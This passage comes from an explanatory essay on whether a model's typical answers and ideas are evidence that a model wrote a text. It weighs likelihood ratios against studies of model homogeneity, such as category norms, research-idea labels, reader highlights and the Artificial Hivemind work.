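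The evidence for a model is weak in this example because so many people plan their meals. It can be stronger where human answers vary more. Suppose the most popular answer has a human share of 2%, and 98 others have 1% each. An exponent of 3 raises the popular answer's model share to only 7.5%, so the ratio of model share to human share is about 4. An exponent of 10 raises it to 91%, and the ratio becomes about 46. A request for a metaphor may be more like this case than the question about food.

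Exponents that large are plausible. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to choose between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%, it chose the likelier one in all 200 trials. On some of their tasks, the model preferred one option so strongly that restoring the 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, while the highest setting available was 2. Undoing an exponent of γ takes a temperature of γ, so this corresponds to an exponent of about 17.

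The simple case also treats each idea as a single text. Preference training acts on whole texts, and an idea's share is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. Suppose a base model gives two ideas equally often, but the first always appears in the same stock phrase and the second in five equally likely versions. The stock phrase has a probability of 50% and each version has 10%. Squaring these probabilities gives 0.25 for the first idea and 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 for the second, so after rescaling their shares become 83% and 17%. Ideas that have a stock phrase should therefore gain more from sharpening than their popularity alone would suggest.

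How someone prompts the model also matters. *Verbalized Sampling* tests prompts that ask for several answers together with their probabilities. In one test, it compared GPT-4.1's answers to "Name a US state" with how often a large collection of web pages gave each state as an answer. Asking directly produced a divergence of 0.54, with most answers falling on a few states. Asking for all the possible answers and their probabilities reduced it to 0.14. In creative writing, such prompts made outputs between 1.6 and 2.1 times as diverse. A person who prompts a chatbot this way and picks from the list brings γ back towards 1. In the simple case, every likelihood ratio would then also approach 1, and no idea would help identify its source.

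Sharpening is not universal either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with people by measuring how often two independent answers to the same question match. In the food example, two people's answers match with probability 0.30 and two model answers with probability 0.49, a ratio of 1.6. On three large public-opinion surveys, three of the four fine-tuned models tested had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, however, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models varied more than the human programmers did. Further training on human answers brought the ratios closer to 1, whether they started above or below it.

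A high ratio of this kind shows only that a model repeats itself more than people do. The ratio would be just as high if the model repeated an answer that hardly anyone gives.

### Where base models and people differ

In practice, a base model's answers do not follow the same distribution as those of unaided people. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) makes the best case for assuming that they do. Base models learn to predict text that people wrote, so they should in effect estimate what a person would say next in a given conversation. If the estimate is good, a human reply should be about as probable under the model as the model's own replies, and the paper reports that base models do give human replies high probabilities.

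Still, predicting what people write is different from predicting how they would answer a question. People seldom write down the obvious, a tendency known as reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that texts mention an object's colour less often when it has one typical colour than when it comes in several. Writers rarely call a banana yellow, yet almost anyone asked for its colour would say so. Larger models seem to partly overcome this problem. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) found that GPT-3 and Google's PaLM matched human judgements of typical colours much better than smaller models had.

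The colour of a banana is an easy case because people agree on it. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 openly available models on stories about characters with true or false beliefs. People answered about 83% of the questions correctly, and the best models about 75%. The models' word probabilities also did not fully explain how people's answers changed with what a character knew.

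Much published advice about libraries or household waste comes from people who write about these subjects for a living, had time to do research and wanted to say something worth printing. A student with ten minutes left in an exam has much less to draw on. So an idea can be common in a model's training data but rare among the people who might have written a particular essay.

The shares a base model gives to different answers also depend on how the prompt opens. Fortier's rubber bands and rivers came from the same model, and only the opening words differed. A chatbot always answers as a helpful assistant, so fine-tuning sharpens something closer to what an assistant would say than to what a random person would. Fine-tuning can also change which answer is most common. With the helpful opening, the Llama base model most often compared language to a bridge, but after supervised fine-tuning it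 most often chose a map. Raising a single set of shares to a power could never do that, because the most common answer always stays the most common.

For the same reason, sharpening human answers would by itself leave models with the same favourites as people. But in the survey of one-word answers described earlier, Parikh found that models and people shared a top answer in only 5 of 14 categories, although 92% of the models' choices were answers that at least one person had given.

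If B(*y*) is the base model's share of an idea, the likelihood ratio splits into two factors:

L(*y*) = [B(*y*)/H(*y*)] × [M(*y*)/B(*y*)].

The left-hand factor measures how far the base model differs from people, and the right-hand factor measures what fine-tuning adds. In the food example, planning meals had a base share of 0.4 and a model share of 0.64, so fine-tuning contributed a factor of 1.6. Now suppose that advice columns constantly recommend planning meals, but only 2% of people think of it unaided. The idea is still exactly as typical of the model, but the left-hand factor is now 20 and the ratio is 32, which is enough to raise a prior of 20% to 89%.

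Suggestions like lending tools in the library example depend on such a mismatch. The chatbot suggested tool lending far more often than free parking, while the students did the reverse. Sharpening could not turn the students' shares into the chatbot's. Either the base model already ranked the two ideas differently from the students, or fine-tuning rewarded tool lending for a reason other than familiarity.

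## Whether people reach the models' favourite answers unaided

The argument's second statement, that people reach a model's usual answers unaided, could mean that at least some people give those answers (the weak reading) or that people give them about as often as models do (the strong reading). Only the strong reading would make the answers uninformative about origin. If a model gives an idea 90% of the time and 5% of people think of it themselves, the idea still counts 18 to 1 in favour of a model.

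### One-word answers

Psychologists have long collected category norms, which record what people name when given a category such as "a fruit". Parikh compared 105 language models with student surveys from a set of norms that Battig and Montague published in 1969 and Van Overschelde and colleagues updated in 2004. Each student listed as many members of a category as they could, and Parikh treated the first item as that student's answer.

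Parikh sent each model 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", and repeated each prompt eight times, always in a new conversation. Parikh then counted identical words, so no one had to judge whether two answers meant the same thing.

Twenty categories appear in both the census and the norms. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. The ratio of these averages, 1.9, isn't a likelihood ratio, because the models' top answer and the people's top answer may be different words. But people can't give the models' favourite more often than they give their own. The models' top share was larger than the people's in 18 of the 20 categories, so in those 18 the models' favourite must have a likelihood ratio above 1.

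The individual answers vary much more than the averages. The table uses a prior probability of 20% for a model source, as before.

| Category | Answer | Model share | Human share | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a model source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Oak | 95% | 31% | 3.1 | 43% |
| Occupation | Doctor | 32% | 33% | 1.0 | 20% |
| Fruit | Orange | 0.4% | 14% | 0.03 | 0.6% |
| Vegetable | Tomato | 0.2% | 11% | 0.02 | 0.5% |

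"Oak" is about as typical of models as an answer can be, and its ratio is almost at the ceiling of 3.2 that its human share allows. It is still weak evidence, because nearly a third of the students said it too. "Doctor" is the one answer in the table that behaves as the original claim predicts. "Orange" shows how much a model's rare answers can reveal, but it points to a person. The models gave it 3 times in 828 answers, while one student in seven put it first. (A model may leave out "tomato" because a tomato is botanically a fruit. Oranges have no such excuse.)

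The figures given earlier for 14 of these categories support only the weak reading. For 92% of the models' choices, at least one student had given the same answer, but the two groups seldom shared a top answer. In that comparison, each model had one vote, which went to its most frequent answer. The models' top answer got 75% of their votes, while the students' top answer got 34%. Parikh calculates that the models' votes were as varied as if spread evenly over 2.2 answers, and the students' as if spread evenly over 8.9.

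The difference in favourites seems to partly predate fine-tuning. For each category, Parikh took about six answers that chatbots often give and checked how four open base models ranked them. The chatbots' favourite already came first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. But the test covered only these answers, so it can't show where a base model would rank "orange".

Teachers rarely have to judge one-word answers, and a model might choose differently when it can write more. Parikh repeated the prompts without the length limit and took the first answer in each reply. Oak's share of tree answers barely changed, from 94% to 95%, while the share of flower answers naming the rose fell from 93% to 85%. Names of people were less stable. When asked for a painter in one word, the models answered Picasso 59% of the time, but without the limit their first answer was most often Vincent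 van Gogh.

The human data are a weaker basis for the comparison. The students answered about twenty years before the models did, and the first item on a long list may differ from the answer someone gives when asked for only one. Students at US universities are also more alike than people in general, so a broader sample would probably give more varied answers. That would lower the human share for most of the models' favourites and raise the ratio. The 20 shared categories are also ones in which the models' answers were unusually concentrated. Across all 96 categories, the models' top answer had a median share of 58%.

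### "Serendipity"

One prompt in the census was to pick a word, with no category given. The models answered "serendipity" 372 times out of 816 (46%). The next most common answer, "apple", came up 44 times.

It seems unlikely that nearly half of people would say "serendipity", but Parikh reports no human baseline for this prompt, and category norms can't provide one. Word frequency in ordinary text is a rough substitute, and by that measure "serendipity" ranks 113th among the 122 different words the models gave. But people asked to pick a word may well look for an interesting one, so they probably choose "serendipity" more often than its frequency in print suggests.

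Even a small survey would resolve much of the uncertainty. The likelihood ratio is 0.46 divided by the share of people who pick "serendipity", so it is 460 if one person in a thousand picks the word and 46 if one in a hundred does. If a researcher asked 100 people and nobody picked it, the 3/*n* rule would put the human share at no more than about 3%. The ratio would then be at least 15, enough to raise a prior of 20% to 79%.

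Fine-tuning seems to have introduced "serendipity" as an answer. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, never gave it in 199 attempts. After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave it in 14% of its answers, more often than any other word. Sharpening can't easily turn a word the base model so rarely picks into the most common answer. Parikh found a possible source in the fine-tuning data, where some invented conversations include a tool that returns random words. The tool returned "serendipity" more often than any other word, though only 21 times, and Parikh treats the link as a correlation.

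Models also have favourite answers when asked for something unusual. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for "an unusual fruit", 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan. Both are unusual answers to "Name a fruit" but typical answers to this request. Whether they suggest a model wrote them depends on how many people would also think of durian when asked for an unusual fruit, which nobody has measured.

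### Kinds of research idea

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared people and models on a task closer to what editors and teachers worry about than naming a tree. They collected 11,683 published papers, about half from machine-learning conferences and half from *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea and identified several earlier works that had probably inspired it. Nine models then each proposed a new idea after reading the titles and abstracts of those earlier works, so their proposals started from the same small set of papers as the published idea.

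GPT-5.4-mini then labelled each idea's motivation and method, choosing from seven labels for each. A "bridge" motivation holds that separate literatures, methods or bodies of evidence should be connected. A "synthesis" method integrates or unifies separate lines of work. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 150 papers and largely agreed with the labels.

Bridge motivations made up 12.1% of the human ideas and 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. That gives likelihood ratios of 3.9 to 5.3. Synthesis methods made up 5.1% of the human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models', for ratios of 4.4 to 7.6. A bridge motivation would raise a 20% prior that a model produced the idea to between 49% and 57%.

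These are among the most typical things the models do, so by the original claim they should tell us least. For motivations, the published figures show the opposite. Chen and colleagues report the total variation distance between each model and the human papers, which is the sum of the amounts by which the model uses some motivations more often than people do. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash it is 40.0 percentage points. Bridge motivations account for 52.2% of the model's ideas and 12.1% of the human ones, and that difference of 40.1 points equals the whole distance, apart from rounding. None of the other six motivations can therefore be noticeably more common in this model's ideas than in the human ones, so its most typical motivation is the only one of the seven that points to a model.

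The pattern is less clear for methods. DeepSeek-V4-Flash most often proposed building a tool or system, in 33% of its ideas. Across the methods it proposed more often than people used them, its excess totals 24.6 percentage points, and synthesis accounts for 17.4 of these. That leaves at most 7.2 points for building things, so people must do it in at least about 26% of their papers, and the model's rate is at most about 1.3 times theirs. The model proposed synthesis less often, in 22.5% of its ideas, but that is 4.4 times the human rate.

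The ratios are larger when the ideas are described more finely. When the researchers reduced each idea to one sentence, the main verb was "integrate" in 34.2% of the ideas from two of the models and 2.35% of the human ones, a ratio of about 15. "Replace" was more common among the human ideas, at 9.13% compared with 0.92% for the models. A proposal to replace one faulty part of an existing method is therefore fairly good evidence of a human author.

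All these ratios use published papers as the human baseline, which leaves out ideas that researchers dropped or reviewers rejected. If researchers often think of connecting two fields and then find that nothing comes of it, bridge ideas will be more common among people's first ideas than in print. If a quarter of people's first ideas were of this kind, the ratios for bridge motivations would fall to between 1.9 and 2.6. First ideas may be the fairer comparison for a student's research proposal. However, the papers date from 2023 to 2026, and some of their authors probably used chatbots, which would make the human ideas look more like the models' and lower the measured ratios.

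The task may also have pushed the models towards bridges. They were told to base an idea only on a handful of papers, whereas the human authors could draw on failed experiments and conversations with colleagues. When Chen and colleagues dropped the prompt's request to synthesise ideas, the share of bridge motivations fell from 50% to 45% for Qwen3-8B and rose from 52% to 55% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The wording of the request therefore matters little, but under both prompts the models still had to say what was missing from a set of papers.

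The comparison group and the model's settings matter more. Qwen3-8B's ratio for bridge motivations is 5.3 in machine learning but 2.4 in *Nature Communications*. Across both fields it is 4.1, and it rises to 5.9 when the model reasons at length before answering. Someone who judged a biology proposal by the machine-learning figure would overestimate the strength of the evidence more than twofold.

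### Choosing which sentences matter

People also reveal their ideas by what they pick out from a text. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) used 2,523 sets of highlights from 120 web documents. Readers had made them on a highlighting platform for their own purposes, without instructions from researchers. Eighteen models ranked every sentence in the same documents by importance, and the researchers kept each model's top fifth. They randomly cut each reader's highlights to the same number and left out readers who had marked too few.

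In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader or model picked 14. Two readers shared about 4.1 picks, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared about 8.7. Much of this overlap comes from sentence position and length, since two selectors who both favour early sentences will often agree by accident. The adjusted figures therefore subtract an estimate of how many matches would remain if each pick could move to a sentence of similar length and position. They are 0.6 sentences for two readers and 2.8 for the two models. Those two models are an unusually close pair, but the median pair of models still shared about 1.3 sentences beyond what position and length predict, more than twice the figure for readers.

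Agreement among models doesn't by itself show that people would choose differently. If models had the same preferences as people, only stronger, they would often agree with each other, but they would also agree with people more often than people agree among themselves. In the invented food-waste example, two people's answers match with probability 0.30, but a person's answer matches the model's with probability 0.35, because the model concentrates on the most popular suggestions.

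The highlights don't show this pattern. No model agreed with readers detectably more than another reader did. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, agreeing on about 0.7 sentences beyond chance, while the median model agreed on about 0.3. Higher agreement was possible, since the combined choices of about six readers matched a further reader's on about 0.8 sentences. So the favourites that models share are not simply the crowd's favourites.

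The researchers also could not describe these favourites in general terms. Sentences that only models chose were longer and came earlier than sentences that only readers chose. After accounting for length and position, the researchers found that none of eleven surface features, such as the use of definitions or the first person, reliably separated the two groups. Someone would therefore have to run the models on an article to learn which of its points they typically choose.

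The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because the comparison used the models' strongest picks but a random selection of what readers had marked. Sampling the models' picks at random too halved the gap between the GPT-5.4 and Claude pair and the readers. The models were also asked to rank sentences by importance, whereas a reader may highlight one because it is funny or useful for work. But asking a model to predict what a reader would mark slightly lowered its agreement with readers. One of the two researchers runs the platform, and its heavier users, who supplied the data, may not read as most people do.

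Agreement with readers on which sentences to pick was nearly three times as high for the 2026 models as for those from 2024, though the newer group also contained more large, commercial models. Agreement between models grew by a similar factor. If both trends continue, the share of people who choose the models' favourites may rise without making those favourites any less distinctive.

### The same hypothesis from a laboratory and a machine

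The clearest cases of people and models arriving at the same specific idea come from science. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how certain stretches of DNA get into many species of bacteria. These stretches, called capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, carry antibiotic resistance genes. Viruses that infect bacteria use their tails to inject DNA, and a given tail works only on some hosts. The team found that the islands take tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different species.

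Before the result was public, Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several AI agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the system returned five explanations within two days, and the first was his team's own. Penadés wondered whether someone had broken into his computer, so he emailed Google to check. Google confirmed that the system had not seen his files.

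Accounts differ somewhat on how much help Co-Scientist had. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) write in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that it had only minimal background information. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the system received the research question and the introduction and reference list from the team's study. The results were still secret because of a pending patent. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* adds that the system could search the web and read research papers, databases and privately submitted documents.

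The writer David Gerard, quoted in ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025), objected that this material included an earlier paper by the same team with the answer in it, and that the system mostly repeated a version of the hypothesis the team had published in 2023. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing, took a milder view, telling Horizons that she wasn't surprised an AI could create new knowledge by combining existing information. She also called the Google study a "showcase paper" that scientists couldn't easily replicate without Google.

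The dispute matters a great deal for judging how inventive the system was, but less for attribution. If the 2023 paper contained most of the answer, specialists who had read it were also likely to think of the tails, so the human share among them would be high. If it contained only scattered clues, the team and the system put them together in the same way. In either case, someone who saw the hypothesis in a grant application could not have told from its content whether the team or the system had supplied it. To measure the human share properly, someone would have to give other microbiologists the same question and reference list, and none of these accounts mentions anyone doing so.

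One striking match is also weak evidence of how often such matches happen. The system offered five hypotheses, and only the first matched the one the team had confirmed. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the others opened new lines of research in the team's laboratories. *Kosmos* (2025) presents seven discoveries by a similar AI system, which analyses scientific datasets. Three reproduced findings that human researchers had already made and that the system had not looked up, including some that were still unpublished or had appeared after its language models were trained. These are also selected examples, so they show that convergence occurs but not how often.

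### When the question has one right answer

Unlike "Name a fruit", Penadés's question has an answer that can be checked against nature. The team could test hypotheses in the laboratory and abandon those that failed. Co-Scientist had no laboratory, but its agents could reject explanations that conflicted with published evidence. Both processes remove wrong answers, however popular or familiar, so people and models with different habits can reach the same answer. No such test would rule out "orange" as a fruit, so differences in habit remain visible in answers to "Name a fruit".

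How strongly a correct answer points to a model depends on how often people also get it right. If a model is right 95% of the time and students are right 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so a correct answer is almost no evidence of which one produced it. The claim that the most model-typical conclusions are the least diagnostic holds best in cases like this, where models almost always give the answer and people reach it nearly as often.

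The ratio changes when the question is too hard for most people. If the model is right 90% of the time and only 2% of students are, a correct answer is 45 times as likely from the model as from a student, which raises a 20% prior probability of model origin to 92%. Such questions have become common. Google DeepMind notes that leading models now do better than human experts on tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A correct solution to one of those problems from an ordinary undergraduate would be good reason to suspect a model, even though the answer is simply the true one.

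A mistake can be better evidence of model origin than a right answer. Suppose a model and a class of students are each wrong 10% of the time, but the model always makes the same mistake while the students' errors are spread evenly over 20 mistakes, including that one. Both give the right answer equally often, so its ratio is 1. The model's mistake makes up 10% of the model's answers and 0.5% of the students', so its ratio is 20. Nakayashiki and Watanabe cite a finding by Goel and colleagues that models' errors on multiple-choice tests grow more alike as the models become more capable. That would make a shared mistake more useful for detecting a model but less useful for identifying which one.

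People can also reach a single right answer in different ways. In the Brown University exam, the convoluted argument, rather than the correctness of the proofs, pointed to ChatGPT.

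## What studies of similar model outputs measure

Calculating a likelihood ratio for an idea requires the share of model answers that contain it and the share of human answers that do. Most research on the similarity of models' answers measures neither share. Researchers usually measure how often, or how closely, pairs of answers to the same question match. The meaning of the result depends on where the two answers came from.

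If both answers came from one model, the researcher is measuring repetition. Two independent answers express the same idea with probability

Σ M(*y*)².

If a researcher compares one answer from each of two models, the match rate measures agreement between the models, Σ M₁(*y*) M₂(*y*), where M₁(*y*) and M₂(*y*) are the shares of each model's answers that are *y*. To find out whether one model's answers are more concentrated than people's, the researcher needs to compare pairs of answers from that model with pairs of human answers, which match with probability Σ H(*y*)², where H(*y*) is the share of human answers that are *y*.

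None of these sums contains the likelihood ratio of any particular idea, because none of them compares a model's answer with a person's.

### Two equally repetitive models

Suppose people and two models each give one answer to the question "What would make train journeys more pleasant?" The shares below are invented.

| Suggestion | Human share | Model A's share | Ratio for A | Model B's share | Ratio for B |
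|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner toilets | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| More seats | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Cheaper coffee | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Live music | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.90 | 90 |

Two answers from Model A match with probability 0.81. The probability is the same for Model B, which has the same four shares assigned to different ideas. Two people's answers match with probability 0.38, so two answers from either model are 2.2 times as likely to match.

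Yet their most common answers differ greatly as evidence. Model A's is also the most common suggestion among people, so finding it raises the probability that the source is a model from 20% to only 31%. Finding Model B's raises it from 20% to 96%. Measuring agreement between models wouldn't reveal this difference either, because chatbots would agree with each other 81% of the time whether they all behaved like Model A or all behaved like Model B.

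If two of a model's answers match with probability *C*, the model share of its most common answer is between *C* and √*C*, which here means between 0.81 and 0.90. A study of repetition can therefore show that a model gives one answer most of the time, but not whether people also tend to give that answer.

### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured both repetition within each model and agreement between models. They built Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,070 open-ended requests that users had sent to GPT-4 chatbots, such as a request for a joke about electric vehicles. In the main experiment, 25 models answered each of 100 requests 50 times. Three people also checked each of 100 requests, and for 89 of them a majority agreed that several answers could be valid.

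The models ran at a temperature of 1 and a "top-p" of 0.9, which means the software drew each token only from the most likely ones, which together make up 90% of the probability. Discarding the rest probably made the answers a little more alike.

The researchers compared answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers. These numbers define an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and the arrows for texts with related meanings tend to point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

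Each model answered each request 50 times, and in 79% of model-request combinations, those 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from two different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the models. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

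Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 most similar. On average, these came from about eight models. If each model's answers had been distinctive, all 50 would have come from a single model.

In a separate test of 42 models, rewording a request lowered the average similarity of answers only slightly, from 0.82 to 0.78. That is encouraging for an investigator who has to estimate model shares without knowing the exact prompt. But an average over whole answers can hide large changes in the share of one answer, as happened with "diamond" in the One-Word Census.

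### One favourite metaphor

The paper's best example is a map of the models' metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputed this description. A flat map reduces the embeddings to two dimensions, and the maps Schaeffer and colleagues made for twelve topics kept only 25% to 41% of the variation.

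Researchers collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 models and had another model, Claude Fable 5, record what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These total more than 100% because some responses contained several metaphors. Among the 617 responses that contained just one, 85.1% used a river and no other comparison exceeded 5.2%.

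The same procedure gave a similar result for the original researchers' shared set of 2,150 responses from 43 models. A river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in 3.3%. Both collections had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Jiang and colleagues had already cautioned that the division into rivers and weavers might be too simple and that embeddings might miss some of the variation in creative writing.

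Time was also an unusually uniform topic. When Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude sort samples of answers by their core idea, the most common idea made up 68% of the answers about time and 72% of those about change, but only 23% of those about nature. A model share measured for one metaphor request can therefore differ greatly from the share for another.

### How similar are two different ideas?

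Any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic, some vocabulary and often a length, whatever ideas they contain. An average similarity of 0.8 for such answers, compared with 0.1 or 0.2 for answers to different requests, is therefore weak evidence that they contain the same ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. When a language model grouped the answers by idea, pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% of them exceeded 0.8. When a clustering algorithm grouped the answers by their embeddings, the median was 0.72 and 32% exceeded 0.8. A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers share an idea. Similarity scores rank a same-idea pair above a different-idea pair about 73% of the time, compared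 with 50% by chance.

Some convergence remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues also tried a sampling method meant to produce more varied text, and 61.2% of pairs still exceeded 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

These figures allow a rough estimate of repetition, although neither paper makes it. Suppose that every pair with the same idea scores above 0.8, and that 20% of pairs with different ideas do too. If *s* is the fraction of pairs that share an idea, then

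*s* + 0.2 × (1 − *s*) = 0.612,

so *s* is about 52%. Using 32% instead of 20% gives 43%. If some pairs with the same idea score below 0.8, *s* must be higher. The two rates come from different sets of models and different settings, so the estimate could be well off, but it suggests that models often do repeat their ideas as well as their style.

The count of eight models is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is well below that, so the models' answers overlap but are not interchangeable.

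Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers, but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions and didn't use them. We therefore don't know how many people would choose the river metaphor. The share could be large, since people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. If 40% of people would choose it when asked for one metaphor, a model share of 85% gives a likelihood ratio of 2.1, which raises a 20% prior probability of model origin to 35%. If only 5% of people would, the ratio is 17 and the probability rises to 81%.

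### Comparisons with people

*Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (Azad and Baten, 2026) compared models with matched samples of people. The human answers were 87 very short stories from a Reddit writing forum, 3,047 unusual uses for everyday objects from 109 people, and 659 smartphone slogans from 95 people. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received similar instructions and gave 50 answers for each story prompt, each object and the slogan task.

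Their measure, crowding, is the average similarity of two answers from the same source, on a scale from 0 to 1. If κ_A is the crowding of a model's answers and κ_H the crowding of people's, the diversity ratio is

ρ = (1 − κ_A) / (1 − κ_H).

A diversity ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a lower ratio means they are more alike. For slogans, crowding was 0.926 for GPT-5.4 and 0.596 for people, so the diversity ratio was (1 − 0.926)/(1 − 0.596), or about 0.18.

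Azad and Baten measured similarity mainly with embeddings, but they also tried measures suited to each task. For stories, they compared one-sentence plot summaries. For uses of objects, they used a language model to judge whether two answers named the same underlying use.

| Task | What they compared | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Full text | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
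| Stories | Plot summary | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Slogans | Full text | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Uses for objects | Full text | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Uses for objects | Underlying use | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

Every ratio is below 1, so all three models were less varied than people on each of these measures. But the gap is much smaller for underlying uses than for the full text of the same answers.

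Part of the reason may be that embeddings respond to wording. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives an example from a study of fitness products. Two people both suggested eating more fruit, but worded it so differently that their answers had a similarity of only 0.37. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. Embeddings can therefore overstate the variety of people's ideas and understate the variety of models' ideas. The comparison of underlying uses is more relevant to an idea that someone has retold.

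Answers can repeat much more often in one group than in another even when the diversity ratio is close to 1. For underlying uses, crowding is the probability that two answers match. Suppose two people name the same use 5% of the time. Claude's ratio of 0.72 would then mean that its answers match about 32% of the time, more than six times as often as people's. Gemini's ratio of 0.94 would mean a match rate of about 11%, twice the human rate. Whatever the human rate is, Claude's must be at least 1 − 0.72, or 28%. Its favourite use for an object must therefore make up at least 28% of its answers, averaged over the five objects.

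But people and models did slightly different tasks. Participants had three minutes to write as many slogans as they could, and the analysis used one chosen at random from each person. The models wrote one slogan at a time. If people's first ideas are more obvious than their later ones, choosing at random makes people look more varied than if each had written only one slogan.

Diversity also depended on the prompt. When Azad and Baten told the models to write as people with various personalities, GPT-5.4's diversity ratio for slogans rose from 0.18 to 0.93, but its ratio for uses of objects barely changed. A low ratio therefore describes a model with a particular prompt and task, so an investigator who doesn't know the prompt can't assume the ratio applies.

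Even with matched human samples, the diversity ratio does not measure how often people give the model's favourite answer. GPT-5.4's ratio would be 0.18 whether many people would write its slogans or nobody would. The human data could help to estimate this frequency. The 659 slogans included 650 different ones, so no single slogan can have appeared more than ten times, or in about 1.5% of the total. If a model gave one exact slogan in half its answers, the likelihood ratio would be at least 33. The likelihood ratio for the idea behind the slogan could be much lower, because the idea could be far more common among people than the exact words.

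### Models that vary more than people

In the programming test by Skobelev and colleagues, only the two versions of Qwen wrote more varied programs than human programmers did, while both of Google's Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem. The researchers compared the programs' structure, ignoring comments and variable names.

The comparison probably overstates the models' variety. The human programs were all accepted solutions, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python, so some of their additional variety may come from different incorrect solutions. The models were also small, with two to four billion parameters.

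Prompting can also make a model's ideas more varied than people's. Deng and colleagues asked people and GPT-4o for ten fitness products each, one after another, and scored the ideas by meaning instead of with embeddings. The model's ideas were less varied than people's with ordinary prompts, but more varied when the researchers gave each session a different everyday persona and told the model to draft short titles, revise them to be more distinct, and then write out the ideas.

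Greater variety in a model's answers can reverse which ideas point to a model. In the food-waste example, a γ above 1 sharpened people's shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A γ of 0.5 flattens them to about 33%, 28%, 23% and 16%, which gives likelihood ratios of 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.6. Planning meals is still the model's most typical answer, but it now slightly favours a person, while the rarest answer, sharing food with neighbours, slightly favours a model.

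This pattern fits the original claim that a model's less typical outputs are better evidence that a model produced them. It depends on the model giving the same ideas as people but spreading its answers more evenly among them. If a model is instead more varied because it gives many ideas that hardly anyone would think of, most of its answers would be strong evidence of a model.

### What similarity is worth as evidence

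A difference in concentration guarantees that answers carry some evidence about their source. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between two sources' match probabilities can't exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their answers. They use the result to study fine-tuning, but it also applies to attribution, because the divergence of a model's answers from people's is the average weight of evidence that the model's answers provide for a model source.

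In the train example, the match probability is 0.81 for each model and 0.38 for people. The square of the gap is about 0.19, or 0.8 decibans. On average, an answer from either model must therefore provide at least that much evidence for a model source, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. The true averages are 1.6 decibans for Model A and 17 for Model B. Concentration alone guarantees very little evidence, and we can't use it to tell a model whose answers are weak evidence from one whose answers are strong evidence.

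Like the habits that AI stories share in *StoryScope*, an answer that many models favour may help distinguish models from people but not from each other. This agreement also makes the model share easier to estimate, because an investigator doesn't need to know which chatbot someone used.

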